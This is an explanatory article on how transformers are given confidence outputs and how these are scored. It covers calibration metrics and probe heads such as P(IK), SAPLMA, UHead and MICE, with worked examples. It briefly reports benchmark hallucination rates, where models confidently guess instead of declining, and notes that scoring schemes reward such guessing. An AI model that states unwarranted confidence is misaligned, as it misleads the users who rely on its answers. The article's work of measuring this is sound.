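# Transformers that report their own confidence: designs, training, and reliability on unfamiliar inputs

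## What a confidence output is and how to score it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models and many systems that predict images, protein structures and other things. A confidence output is a value that a model gives alongside its prediction to show how far a user can trust that prediction. Standard transformers have no output built for this, so researchers have added one in several ways. Some attach a small module that reads the network's internal state, some add a special token to the vocabulary, and others replace the output layer or rebuild the attention mechanism so that it carries uncertainty along with content. With any of these designs, researchers have to define what the confidence value should mean and then measure whether it fits that definition.

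In the autumn of 2026 several companies began to sell confidence outputs as a product. The testing firm Artificial Analysis describes these "decision models" as choosing from a fixed set of options and returning a probability for each. OpenAI built its version on its model GPT-6 Luna and opened it to all developers on October 22, as it announced in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), the programmer Willison describes sending the beta version a photograph of two pelicans and asking whether the image contained any mammals. It returned a probability of 0.0, which was correct for that picture. Whether a user should trust the next 0.0, or a 0.8, depends on how often options given those probabilities have proved correct over many questions.

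### From tokens to probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from other tokens into each token's vector. It computes a weight for each of the other positions and adds up their contents in proportion to those weights. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

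After the last layer, an output layer converts the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of token i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next token. Because most deployed models draw at random, the same question can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on another.

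Pretraining adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. To train a confidence output, developers can freeze the main model (leave its weights fixed) and train only the new part, or they can let the whole network change. The advantage of freezing is that the model's answers stay the same, so the correctness labels needed for training, which mark each answer as right, wrong or somewhere in between, stay valid. If the main model changes too, its answers may shift, and labels collected beforehand may no longer apply.

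### Why the softmax is an incomplete measure of trust

The probabilities a model already produces can serve as a measure of confidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the sequence probability, the standard untrained baseline, which papers often list as MSP. It needs nothing beyond the model's normal output, and any new design has to beat it.

The weakness of sequence probability is that it measures the likelihood of a particular wording rather than of the fact it expresses. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 0.4 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "It's Canberra" and 0.2 to "The capital is Canberra". These answers state the same fact and have a combined probability of 0.9, but the most likely one gets only 0.4. Sequence probability also falls as answers get longer, whether or not they are correct. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and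 a hundred multiply to 0.006. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, call this a "severe length bias" and consider sequence probability unsuitable for long reasoning.

Averaging token probabilities instead of multiplying them removes the effect of length, but it can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose a sentence has twenty tokens, of which nineteen are connecting words with probability 0.99 and one is the date the user asked for, with probability 0.3. The average is 0.96. Mao and colleagues describe the same problem in real outputs, where likely tokens with little meaning dominate the aggregate.

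Both faults make the number hard to interpret, and a better summary of the token probabilities might partly fix them. A high probability on a wrong answer is harder to fix. Pretraining teaches the model to assign high probability to likely continuations, so an error that is common in the training text can get a high probability for the same reason a fact does, and the softmax output doesn't distinguish the two.

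A model's own choice to answer or decline is another possible signal, but in late 2026 it was still a poor one in several leading systems. Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience, whose current version has 3,000 private, open-answer questions that models must answer without tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. The firm measures guessing with a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to declined ones, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published by the firm on October 28, put the rate at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer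 flagship, which therefore guessed more than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship before it.

The rate needs to be read together with accuracy, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about one in twenty of all questions. It declined more than a third of all questions. A model with the same accuracy and a rate of 50% would give a wrong answer to about one question in five.

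Models have improved over the year, although changes to the test make the progress harder to measure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, both with 39% accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate on the older questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, the firm removed saturated and public questions and added new ones, as it explained when it launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Rates from before and after this revision are therefore not directly comparable. High rates may be partly due to how developers grade their models. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones give models and the laboratories that train them an incentive to attempt every question.

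These rates concern a yes-or-no choice. A model that guesses often may still have internal signals that distinguish its guesses from what it knows, and most work on confidence outputs tries to turn those signals into a number.

### What the number may refer to

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model writes a paragraph that gives the year as 1932. A confidence of 0.8 could apply to several things.

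The most common reading of an 80% confidence is that this particular answer has an 80% chance of being right. Perfect calibration in this sense means that among all answers given confidence p, a share p is correct. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call this response calibration. They distinguish the chance that a given answer is right from the chance that the model can answer the question at all, which earlier work tended to conflate. They define the second as the model's expected accuracy on the question, written μ, which is the share of correct answers if one sampled the model on the same question infinitely many times. They estimated μ from 100 sampled answers per question. A confidence value that matches μ is calibrated to capability, and a system can produce it before the model starts answering.

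For a classifier that always returns the same label for the same picture, confidence in the answer and confidence in the ability to answer coincide. For a model that samples its text they come apart, and Yang and colleagues worked out by how much. Take a question with μ = 0.6. A confidence of 0.6 describes the model's ability on it exactly, so its squared error against μ is zero. Now judge the same 0.6 against single answers, which count as 1 when right and 0 when wrong. The squared error is 0.16 in six cases out of ten and 0.36 in the other four, or 0.24 on average. That 0.24 is μ(1 − μ), the variance of correctness from one sample to the next. Their theorem states the general rule:

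capability error = average response error − variance of correctness across samples

The two kinds of confidence therefore have different ideal values. A perfect confidence output for single answers would be 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, while a perfect estimate of ability would often fall between 0 and 1.

The better choice depends on how the confidence output will be used. An engineer may want to know how often at least one of k attempts at a problem will succeed, which is 1 − (1 − μ)^k, where μ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At μ = 0.1, sixteen attempts succeed at least once 81% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested such forecasts on 500 competition mathematics problems. For the model Qwen3-8B and 64 attempts, a forecaster given the correctness of one sampled answer had a mean squared error of 0.154. A simple probe trained to predict μ had an error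 of only 0.013. Such a probe is a small trained module of the kind that later sections call a confidence head. An estimate of ability is less useful for deciding whether to rely on a particular answer, because it takes no account of what the model wrote. Yang and colleagues recommend response calibration for that purpose.

A confidence value can also be attached to each claim or token in an answer. In the paragraph about the bridge, the year may be wrong while the name of the river is right, and a reader could use separate values to decide which sentence to check. High confidence in each part does not imply high confidence in the whole. One test in Artificial Analysis' Decision Index asks fifteen questions about each document. When it launched version 2 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the decision model Drex Max v1.1 got 97% of the individual answers right but got all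 fifteen right on only 63% of the documents. Independent errors would produce the same result, since 0.97 to the fifteenth power is 0.63. A confidence of 0.97 in each answer and 0.63 in all fifteen being right could both be perfectly calibrated.

A model that predicts a number, such as a distance or a temperature, will almost never hit the exact value, so it is rarely useful to ask whether the prediction is right. Users want to know the expected size of the error, such as two degrees. This kind of confidence output has units, and it can be scored by comparing predicted errors with actual ones.

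A confidence output can also represent how much a network's predictions vary across different settings of its weights. Many settings can fit the same training data about equally well, and the more their predictions for an input differ, the less the data determine the prediction. This spread does not directly measure correctness, since all the settings may share the same mistake.

### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar inputs

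A confidence output read as a spread can reflect two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. More data could remove only the epistemic uncertainty.

Two coins show the difference. Someone has tossed the first a million times and knows it to be fair. Nobody has ever tossed the second, which may have any bias from 0 to 1 with equal plausibility. For the next toss of either coin the best probability of heads is 0.5, and the variance of the outcome (heads as 1, tails as 0) is 0.25. But the variance splits into two parts:

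total variance = average variance within each possible bias + variance between the possible biases

For the fair coin, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0. For the unknown coin, the aleatoric part is 1/6 and the epistemic part is 1/12, which shrinks toward zero as repeated tosses reveal the bias. The predicted probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

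The same holds for a language model's 0.5. "When did the constitution come into force?" has no single answer until the user names a country, and further training can't change that. The population of an obscure village has a definite answer, but the model may never have seen it in training. The model can resolve the first uncertainty by asking the user which country they mean, and the second by searching or consulting someone who knows. The distinction is less clear in real data than with coins because it depends on what information counts as given. Once the user names the country, an ambiguity that looked irreducible is gone. The randomness in Yang and colleagues' variance term is of a third kind, which comes from sampling tokens. A developer can remove it by always taking the most likely token, without teaching the model anything.

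Epistemic uncertainty matters most on inputs unlike the training data. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source than the data used to train the model or its confidence output. Near shift is a change to a new dataset of the same kind, while far shift is a change to a new task or domain. For a confidence output trained on trivia questions, another trivia collection is near, and mathematics problems or medical notes are far. Confidence should fall as the shift grows and errors become more common, but very often it does not fall enough, and calibration measured on familiar data does not carry over to the new data. Each score described below therefore applies only to a model on a particular set of questions.

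### Scoring the number

A confidence output can be scored on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a score can be good at either without being good at the other.

For example, two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A reports a confidence of 0.7 for every answer. Model B reports 0.9 for seven answers, six of them right, and 0.4 for the other three, one of them right. The two models compare as follows on four common measures.

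| Measure | Best value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 1 (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.21 | 0.155 |
| Prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) | 1 (chance gives 0) | 0 | 0.52 |

ECE measures calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. Model A has one group, with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.7, so its ECE is 0. Model B has two groups. The group at confidence 0.9 has accuracy 6/7 (0.857), a gap of 0.043, and the group at 0.4 has accuracy 1/3, a gap of 0.067. The groups contain 70% and 30% of the answers, so the weighted average of the gaps is an ECE of 0.05.

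AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. In Model A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. In Model B the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower in one and equal in eight, so its AUROC is (12 + 4)/21, or 0.76.

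The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Model A's squared error is 0.09 on each of seven answers and 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. Model B has a squared error of 0.81 on its one confident mistake but only 0.01 on each of six other answers, and its average across all its answers is 0.155.

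PRR measures how much the quality of the remaining answers rises as the least confident ones are discarded, scaled so that random discarding scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Discarding Model B's three answers at 0.4 raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.857 on the remaining seven. A perfect ordering would have ranked the three wrong answers lowest, and discarding them would have raised accuracy to 1.00. Model B therefore gains 0.157 out of a possible 0.30, a ratio of 0.52, and in this small example the ratio is the same however many answers are discarded. Unlike AUROC in its usual form, PRR also works when correctness labels are grades, as they often are for translations or summaries.

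Model B is less well calibrated than Model A but more useful. A user who accepts every answer with confidence above 0.5 accepts all ten of Model A's answers, including three errors. With Model B, the same user accepts seven answers, including one error, and passes the other three to a colleague, one of them unnecessarily. Changing the threshold doesn't help with Model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence, so any threshold accepts all of them or none. A constant confidence like this can still be perfectly calibrated if it equals the model's average accuracy.

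The reverse failure, good discrimination with poor calibration, is at least as common in practice. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes a decision model that looks for faulty conversations in the logs of an automated assistant. If the model gives every faulty conversation a failure probability of 0.40 and every sound one 0.10, its AUROC is 1 and a threshold of 0.30 separates the two kinds without error, but the default threshold of 0.50 misses every faulty conversation. Poor calibration of this sort is easy to fix. One can move the threshold, or use labelled examples to learn a rule that maps each raw score to the accuracy observed at that score. These fixes don't help with poor discrimination, because if a wrong answer scores above a right one, a mapping that preserves the order of the scores will keep it there.

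The Brier score is arguably the best single summary because it responds to both properties. It divides exactly into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating answers into groups of different accuracy, plus a constant set by the overall accuracy. For Model A these are 0, 0 and 0.21. For Model B they are 0.003, 0.058 and 0.21, so its penalty for miscalibration is very small compared with its credit for separating answers.

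The Brier score can also be interpreted in terms of decisions. Artificial Analysis uses it in the headline figure of its Decision Index, 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score), which it explains as the payoff from acting whenever confidence clears a threshold and passing the question on otherwise, averaged over all thresholds. The formula follows if, at threshold t, acting on a right answer gains 1 − t points, acting on a wrong one loses t, and passing the question on scores zero. Acting then gains points on average exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t, so a high t represents a setting where mistakes are serious. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, a right answer with confidence p gains p − p²/2 points and a wrong one loses p²/2. Multiplying the result by 100 and adding 50 gives the firm's score, which is 74.5 for Model A and 77.25 for Model B. This average treats all thresholds as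 equally likely, so a hospital that would only ever act above 0.95 should look at that range separately.

Small samples distort all of these measures, ECE most visibly. A model can't get exactly 90% of seven answers right. The closest it can get is six, or about 85.7%, so even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.9 will show a gap of at least 0.043. Model B's ECE of 0.05 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. With larger samples, ECE still depends on how the answers are divided into groups, and in a wide group, overconfidence in one half can cancel out underconfidence in the other.

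Brier scores from different tests are not comparable unless one knows how hard the tests were. If a model answers 5% of the questions correctly, a constant confidence of 0.05 gets a Brier score of 0.048, which looks excellent even though a constant gives no information about any single question. Yang and colleagues used random numbers as a baseline when they asked Qwen3-8B to state in words how likely it was to answer questions from SimpleQA, a hard factual test. The stated values had a Brier score of 0.47 against the model's measured ability, while random numbers between 0 and 1 scored 0.31. After they remapped the stated values using labelled examples, the score fell to 0.027, probably mostly because the remapping lowered the values, and low values are nearly always right on this test.

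A constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy is a stricter baseline than random numbers, and it changes how one reads published results. On the document test in the Decision Index, Cloudflare's Clef gets 36% of documents fully right, and the cheaper Celeris-1.1 Decision gets 24%. The two still tie on the firm's score because Celeris has a better Brier score, 0.15 against Clef's 0.27. Artificial Analysis attributes that difference to better calibration in Celeris, but some of it comes from accuracy alone, since the constant baseline would score 0.18 for Celeris and 0.23 for Clef. Celeris does better than its baseline, while Clef does worse than if it had assigned a confidence of 0.36 to every document.

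## Adding a head that reads the network's internal state

The most common way to add a confidence score is to train a small head on signals from inside the network, without changing the main model's answers. A developer runs the model on many inputs, saves its hidden states or attention weights, records whether each answer is correct, and trains the head to predict correctness from the saved signals. When the model answers a new question, the head takes the same kinds of signals and returns a confidence score.

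Reading the network's internal state only works if that state contains information about correctness that the wording of the answer doesn't reveal. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, give a reason to expect that it does. A language model can't take back a token after writing it. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible start to a sentence, because Pluto was once the smallest planet, but there are few true ways to finish it. In 2023 GPT-4 finished it by claiming that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet, which is false. The text after a false statement also tends to differ from the text after a true one, for instance because a correction follows. A signal of whether the last statement was true can therefore help a network predict the next token, even if the signal comes too late to prevent the error.

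### P(IK): predicting success before the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic built an early and influential head. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they trained language models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The head adds one output to the network, separate from the scores for the next token. The team read this output at the last token of the question, so the value is available before the model starts its answer.

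To create the training targets, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question from the model and marked each one right or wrong. A question with 20 right answers entered the training set 30 times, 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The loss on that question is lowest when the head returns 20/30, or 0.67. P(IK) is therefore an estimate of ability, which Yang and colleagues write as μ. Lucky guesses can also raise P(IK). In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would get a P(IK) of about 0.75 by picking numbers at random.

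P(IK) was very well calibrated for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, on new questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. The team then tried the trivia-trained head on other tasks and compared it with a head also trained on arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Neither head was trained on GSM8k, a set of math word problems.

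| Task | AUROC, trivia training only | AUROC, four training tasks | Brier score, trivia training only | Brier score, four training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained head ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was a poor 0.194. Adding arithmetic to the training data improved that to 0.042. Much of the original error probably came from scores that were too high or too low overall, rather than from their order. On LAMBADA, both the ranking and the Brier score were worse. The head gave almost every passage a low score, and its Brier score was 0.431, well above the 0.25 that a constant confidence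 of 0.5 would get.

Outside trivia, the trivia-trained head was mostly underconfident, meaning the model answered more questions correctly than P(IK) predicted. More varied training reduced the calibration error on GSM8k but made the head overconfident there instead of underconfident. A developer therefore can't correct P(IK) on unfamiliar inputs by raising every score by a fixed amount, since that would make the head with more varied training worse.

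P(IK) did respond sensibly to some kinds of input absent from its training. When the team asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Hints for solving a GSM8k problem also raised the score. Bad hints partly misled the head but gave lower scores than good ones, and hints copied from a different problem lowered the score.

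A head like this might measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text, then compared its scores on trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only A got right and 0.41 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions only B got right and 0.41 on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the gaps are small, and general difficulty may account for much of the rest of what it measures.

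Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire network along with the head, so the network that produced the scores was not quite the same one that had produced the 30 sampled answers. This sets their work apart from the later heads.

### SAPLMA: a classifier on one layer

Azaria and Mitchell kept the main model frozen and scored finished statements instead of questions. Their method, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), passes a statement through the model and takes the hidden state of the last token at one chosen layer, which in their models was a list of 4,096 numbers. A small feedforward network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units turns this list into an estimated probability that the statement is true. This classifier has about 1.1 million weights, compared with roughly 7 billion in each of the main models they tested, OPT-6.7b and Llama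 2 7B.

Their data consisted of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They built most of the sentences from tables. For example, a true sentence gave hydrogen's atomic number, and a false one replaced it with another element's. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that the classifier could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

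Half of the sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. SAPLMA reached an average accuracy of 71% with OPT and 83% with Llama 2. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it directly whether a sentence was true gave only 54%. SAPLMA was most accurate when it read the 20th of 32 layers in OPT and the 16th in Llama 2. Reading the last layer gave only 64% and 71%, respectively. Azaria and Mitchell had suspected that the last layer would work less well because it mainly serves to choose the next token.

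The SAPLMA classifier also favored common falsehoods less than sequence probability did. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", while SAPLMA gave them truth scores of 0.03 and 0.62. SAPLMA was less reliable with rare words. It gave a score of 0.05 to the statement that Kevin Durant is a "basketeer", an unusual word for a basketball player.

Results were weaker on sentences that the model had written itself, which is the case that matters for a confidence output. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT generate 245 factual sentences and asked three people to check them. The 28th layer now performed best, with 64% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76. The errors were partly due to poor calibration, as SAPLMA rated about 70% of the sentences as true when only 49% were. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold of 0.88, accuracy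 on the rest rose to 71%. The 20th layer, which had worked best on the sentences built from tables, reached only 66% even with its own adjusted threshold.

Anyone who uses SAPLMA therefore has to choose the layer and the threshold using data that resembles the intended use. *LUMOS* (October 2026), a study that follows facts from a model's training data to its answers, still used SAPLMA. It chose the layer by trying several and keeping the one with the highest AUROC on held-out data. It also adapted the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring the question together with each option and predicting the highest-scoring option.

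The original SAPLMA gives one score per sentence, and Azaria and Mitchell fed each sentence to the model separately. In a long answer, the hidden state at the end of a sentence also reflects everything before it, including earlier errors. Azaria and Mitchell suggested subtracting the hidden state at the end of the previous statement, but left this for later work.

### UHead: a small transformer on attention weights

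UHead, short for uncertainty head, is a larger module that scores each claim in a long answer. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, replaced hidden states with attention weights and the logarithms of the highest token probabilities at each position, both taken from the frozen model. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention mechanisms in parallel, called attention heads (unrelated to confidence heads), and UHead uses the weights that every attention head gives to the last few tokens. The setting that worked best used two previous tokens, which gives 2,048 weights for each token in a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads.

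From these signals UHead computes a score for a claim as follows:

1. A small network compresses each token's long list of features into a shorter vector.
2. UHead adds a marker to each vector that tells tokens inside the claim from tokens outside it.
3. A transformer encoder with one or two layers combines information across the whole answer.
4. UHead averages the resulting vectors over the tokens of the claim.
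5. A two-layer classifier turns the average into the probability that the claim is false.

Confidence in the claim is 1 minus the head's probability that the claim is false. Training minimises binary cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the head gives a false claim a 0.9 chance of being false, the loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11. If it gives the same claim a 0.1 chance of being false, the loss is 2.30.

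The team had the main model write the training texts itself, since invented errors might differ from the model's own. They asked for biographies of fairly famous people, whose lives the model would know in part. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then split each text into short claims and judged each claim as supported, unsupported or impossible to assess. Having it write out its reasoning before giving a one-word verdict made the labels substantially better. The 3,300 biographies written by Mistral 7B yielded 57,671 claims. Labelling one model's biographies cost about $100, or less than a fifth of a cent per claim.

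Shelmanov and colleagues compared several sets of features using PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the head flags. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall, and flagging claims at random gives a score roughly equal to the share of claims that are false. On held-out biographies, a head using attention weights and token probabilities scored 0.642, while one using only hidden states scored 0.582. Adding hidden states to the other two signals lowered the score to 0.589. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while heads that used attention could train for ten passes without overfitting. The researchers concluded that hidden states carry too much information about the subject matter. However, that comparison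 covered only biographies. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) retested both designs under stronger shifts and found that a simple SAPLMA on a middle layer performed better than UHead.

In the original tests, the team trained every head only on biographies, then applied it to seven other subjects. The results for Mistral 7B are below. "Claim probability" is sequence probability computed over only the claim's tokens, and SAPLMA here scores each token and averages the scores over the claim.

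| Subject | Random | Claim probability | SAPLMA | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

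UHead scored higher than the other methods on every subject except landmarks. It scored 0.34 on landmarks and 0.66 on biographies, but false claims were much rarer on landmarks, so random flagging also scored lower there. UHead scored 2.3 times as high as random flagging on biographies and 2.8 times as high on landmarks.

The eight subjects have a lot in common, though. Every test list contained 100 famous items, and every prompt asked for a short factual account of one of them, such as a person's biography or a city's history. GPT-4o also split and labelled the claims in both the training and the test sets, so a head that had partly learned GPT-4o's labelling habits would have kept that advantage on all eight. The results are good evidence that UHead works on new subjects within one kind of writing task, but little evidence that it works on mathematics, summaries or conversation. Adding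 the other subjects to the training data barely changed the scores (from 0.37 to 0.39 on events, for example), which also suggests that biographies were already similar to the other subjects.

With Gemma 2 9B, a head trained on English biographies also beat random flagging on Chinese and German ones. It scored 0.54 in Chinese, compared with 0.23 for random flagging, and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.15.

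### Persian medical models

Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) separately tested the UHead design in *Gaokerena*, with a new language, subject and labelling model. They adapted the 8-billion-parameter model Aya Expanse to medicine in Persian and trained a head for each of two versions. Gaokerena-V had extra training on medical text, and Gaokerena-R had extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

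Before training the heads, they asked several models the same questions five times and checked whether each model's answers agreed. On 168 questions from an Iranian medical examination, Gaokerena-V chose the same option in all five runs only 10 times, while Aya Expanse, which was slightly less accurate, did so 44 times. Med-Gemma's five answers agreed on every question, but it was right on only 37.5% of them. Judged by agreement alone, it would have looked certain of all its mistakes. Repeated asking also takes more compute, since it requires five answers per question, while a head needs only a single pass.

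Each Gaokerena model answered 1,600 medical questions in Persian to provide training data for the heads. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked the claims in these answers, more than 50,000 for each model, and labeled about 18% of them false. An earlier prototype used training data translated from English, but translation blurred the meaning of claims and made them hard to match to the right tokens. The final heads used the four highest token probabilities and the attention to the previous three tokens, and the main model was frozen. Because true claims outnumbered false ones by more than four to one, the team gave false claims correspondingly more weight in the loss.

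On new questions, the head for Gaokerena-V had a PR-AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.21 for random flagging, and the head for Gaokerena-R had 0.47, compared with 0.17. Their AUROCs were 0.785 and 0.781. At its default threshold, the Gaokerena-V head caught 58% of the false claims, and 45% of the claims it flagged were false. The Gaokerena-R head caught 81%, but only 30% of the claims it flagged were false. Ghassabi and colleagues attribute this difference to where training happened to stop, and advise choosing the threshold based on how much checking a user can do.

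Each test set had only 50 answers, and errors within an answer tend to occur together, so small differences between the two heads are weak evidence that one is better. The project supports the claim that developers can rebuild UHead for a new language and field with fresh labels. Because the test questions came from the same pool as the training questions, it didn't test whether a trained head keeps working when the field changes.

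### MICE: comparing layers before a tool call

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) built a confidence estimator for models that act through software tools, for example by deleting a file or placing an order. The estimator uses the way an output takes shape across the network's layers. They expected a tool call that emerges gradually over the second half of the network to be more trustworthy than one that changes abruptly in the last few layers.

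MICE (model-internal confidence estimators) first lets the model write its tool call as usual. It then applies the output layer to the hidden states of every earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, and takes the most likely token at each position to get one preliminary text per layer. For a question about the date one year after October 15, 2022, Llama 3 8B produced gibberish at layers 5 and 15, a rough version of the call at layer 31, and a clean one at layer 32, the last. MICE uses BERTScore, which compares texts using a separate language model, to measure how similar each preliminary text is to the final call. A simple classifier (logistic regression or a random forest) turns these similarities and the call's sequence probability into a confidence value.

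MICE was trained on 1,500 examples covering 50 tools and scored by the results of acting on its confidence. A correct call earned 1 point, no call earned 0, and a wrong call lost an amount that depended on the risk level. At high risk, a wrong call lost 9 points, so calling the tool made sense only when confidence was above 0.9. For Llama 3 8B, acting on the raw sequence probability lost an average of 0.323 points per question. Two baselines that recalibrated this probability scored exactly 0, the same as never calling a tool. MICE with a random forest gained 0.024 points. At medium risk, where a wrong call lost 1 point, it gained 0.100, compared with 0.033 for the better recalibrated baseline.

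Nearly all of the improvement at high risk came from recalibration, which stopped the agent from making bad calls. MICE added a small gain by identifying some safe calls. Its calibration error of 0.040 was about the same as those of the recalibrated baselines (0.039 and 0.041), so the gain came from better separating correct calls from incorrect ones. Much of the advantage disappeared for tools absent from the training data. Averaged over all levels of risk, the random forest's score for Llama 3 8B fell from 0.144 to 0.096, below the best baseline's 0.118.

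### Cost, access and choice

Running a head takes little computation compared with running the main model. In Shelmanov and colleagues' timings on Mistral 7B, SAPLMA added 4.7% to the computing time and UHead 4.9%. Since UHead takes up about ten times as much memory (40 megabytes against 4) but is hardly slower, most of the extra time probably goes into extracting the signals. The best untrained method they tested added 8.6% and needed an auxiliary model of 1.5 gigabytes. These figures exclude splitting an answer into claims, for which the researchers used GPT-4o in their experiments and recommend a small specialised model in practice. They also released heads that score single tokens and don't need this step.

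MICE applies the output layer at every depth and then uses a second model to compare dozens of texts. This is manageable for a tool call of a few dozen tokens, but the computation would add up over long answers. P(IK) needs only one pass over the question. If developers fine-tune the whole network, as Kadavath and colleagues did, they must either use the fine-tuned network for answering too or keep a second full copy for scoring. Yang and colleagues' probe for predicting μ suggests that a much smaller module can do the same job.

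All of these designs need access to the model's internal state. A customer using a closed model through an API usually gets only the text and perhaps some token probabilities, so they can't train any of these heads. UHead is the hardest to add to an existing system, because many fast implementations of attention never store the attention weights it needs.

A head in the style of P(IK) suits decisions made before the model answers, such as whether to search the web or pass the question to a stronger model. For short answers, SAPLMA is a sensible first choice because it is easy to build and gives a baseline for more complex heads to beat. UHead suits long factual texts in which a few false claims sit among many true ones, provided the developer can label thousands of claims from the intended field. MICE suits short, structured actions where errors have serious consequences, and it works best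 when the training examples include the tools the agent will use.

A head can only find errors that leave some trace in the network. Shelmanov and colleagues warn that a model that learned misinformation in training will repeat it with confidence, and that an uncertainty head won't solve this problem.

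## Giving the model a confidence token

A language model can also report its confidence through a special token that it writes along with the answer. The developer adds the token to the vocabulary, fine-tunes the model to use it, and reads the confidence score from the token's probability. This method needs no separate head, but the fine-tuning changes the model that writes the answers.

Fine-tuning of this kind usually uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. These matrices, called an adapter, often amount to less than 1% of the model's size, and removing them restores the original model.

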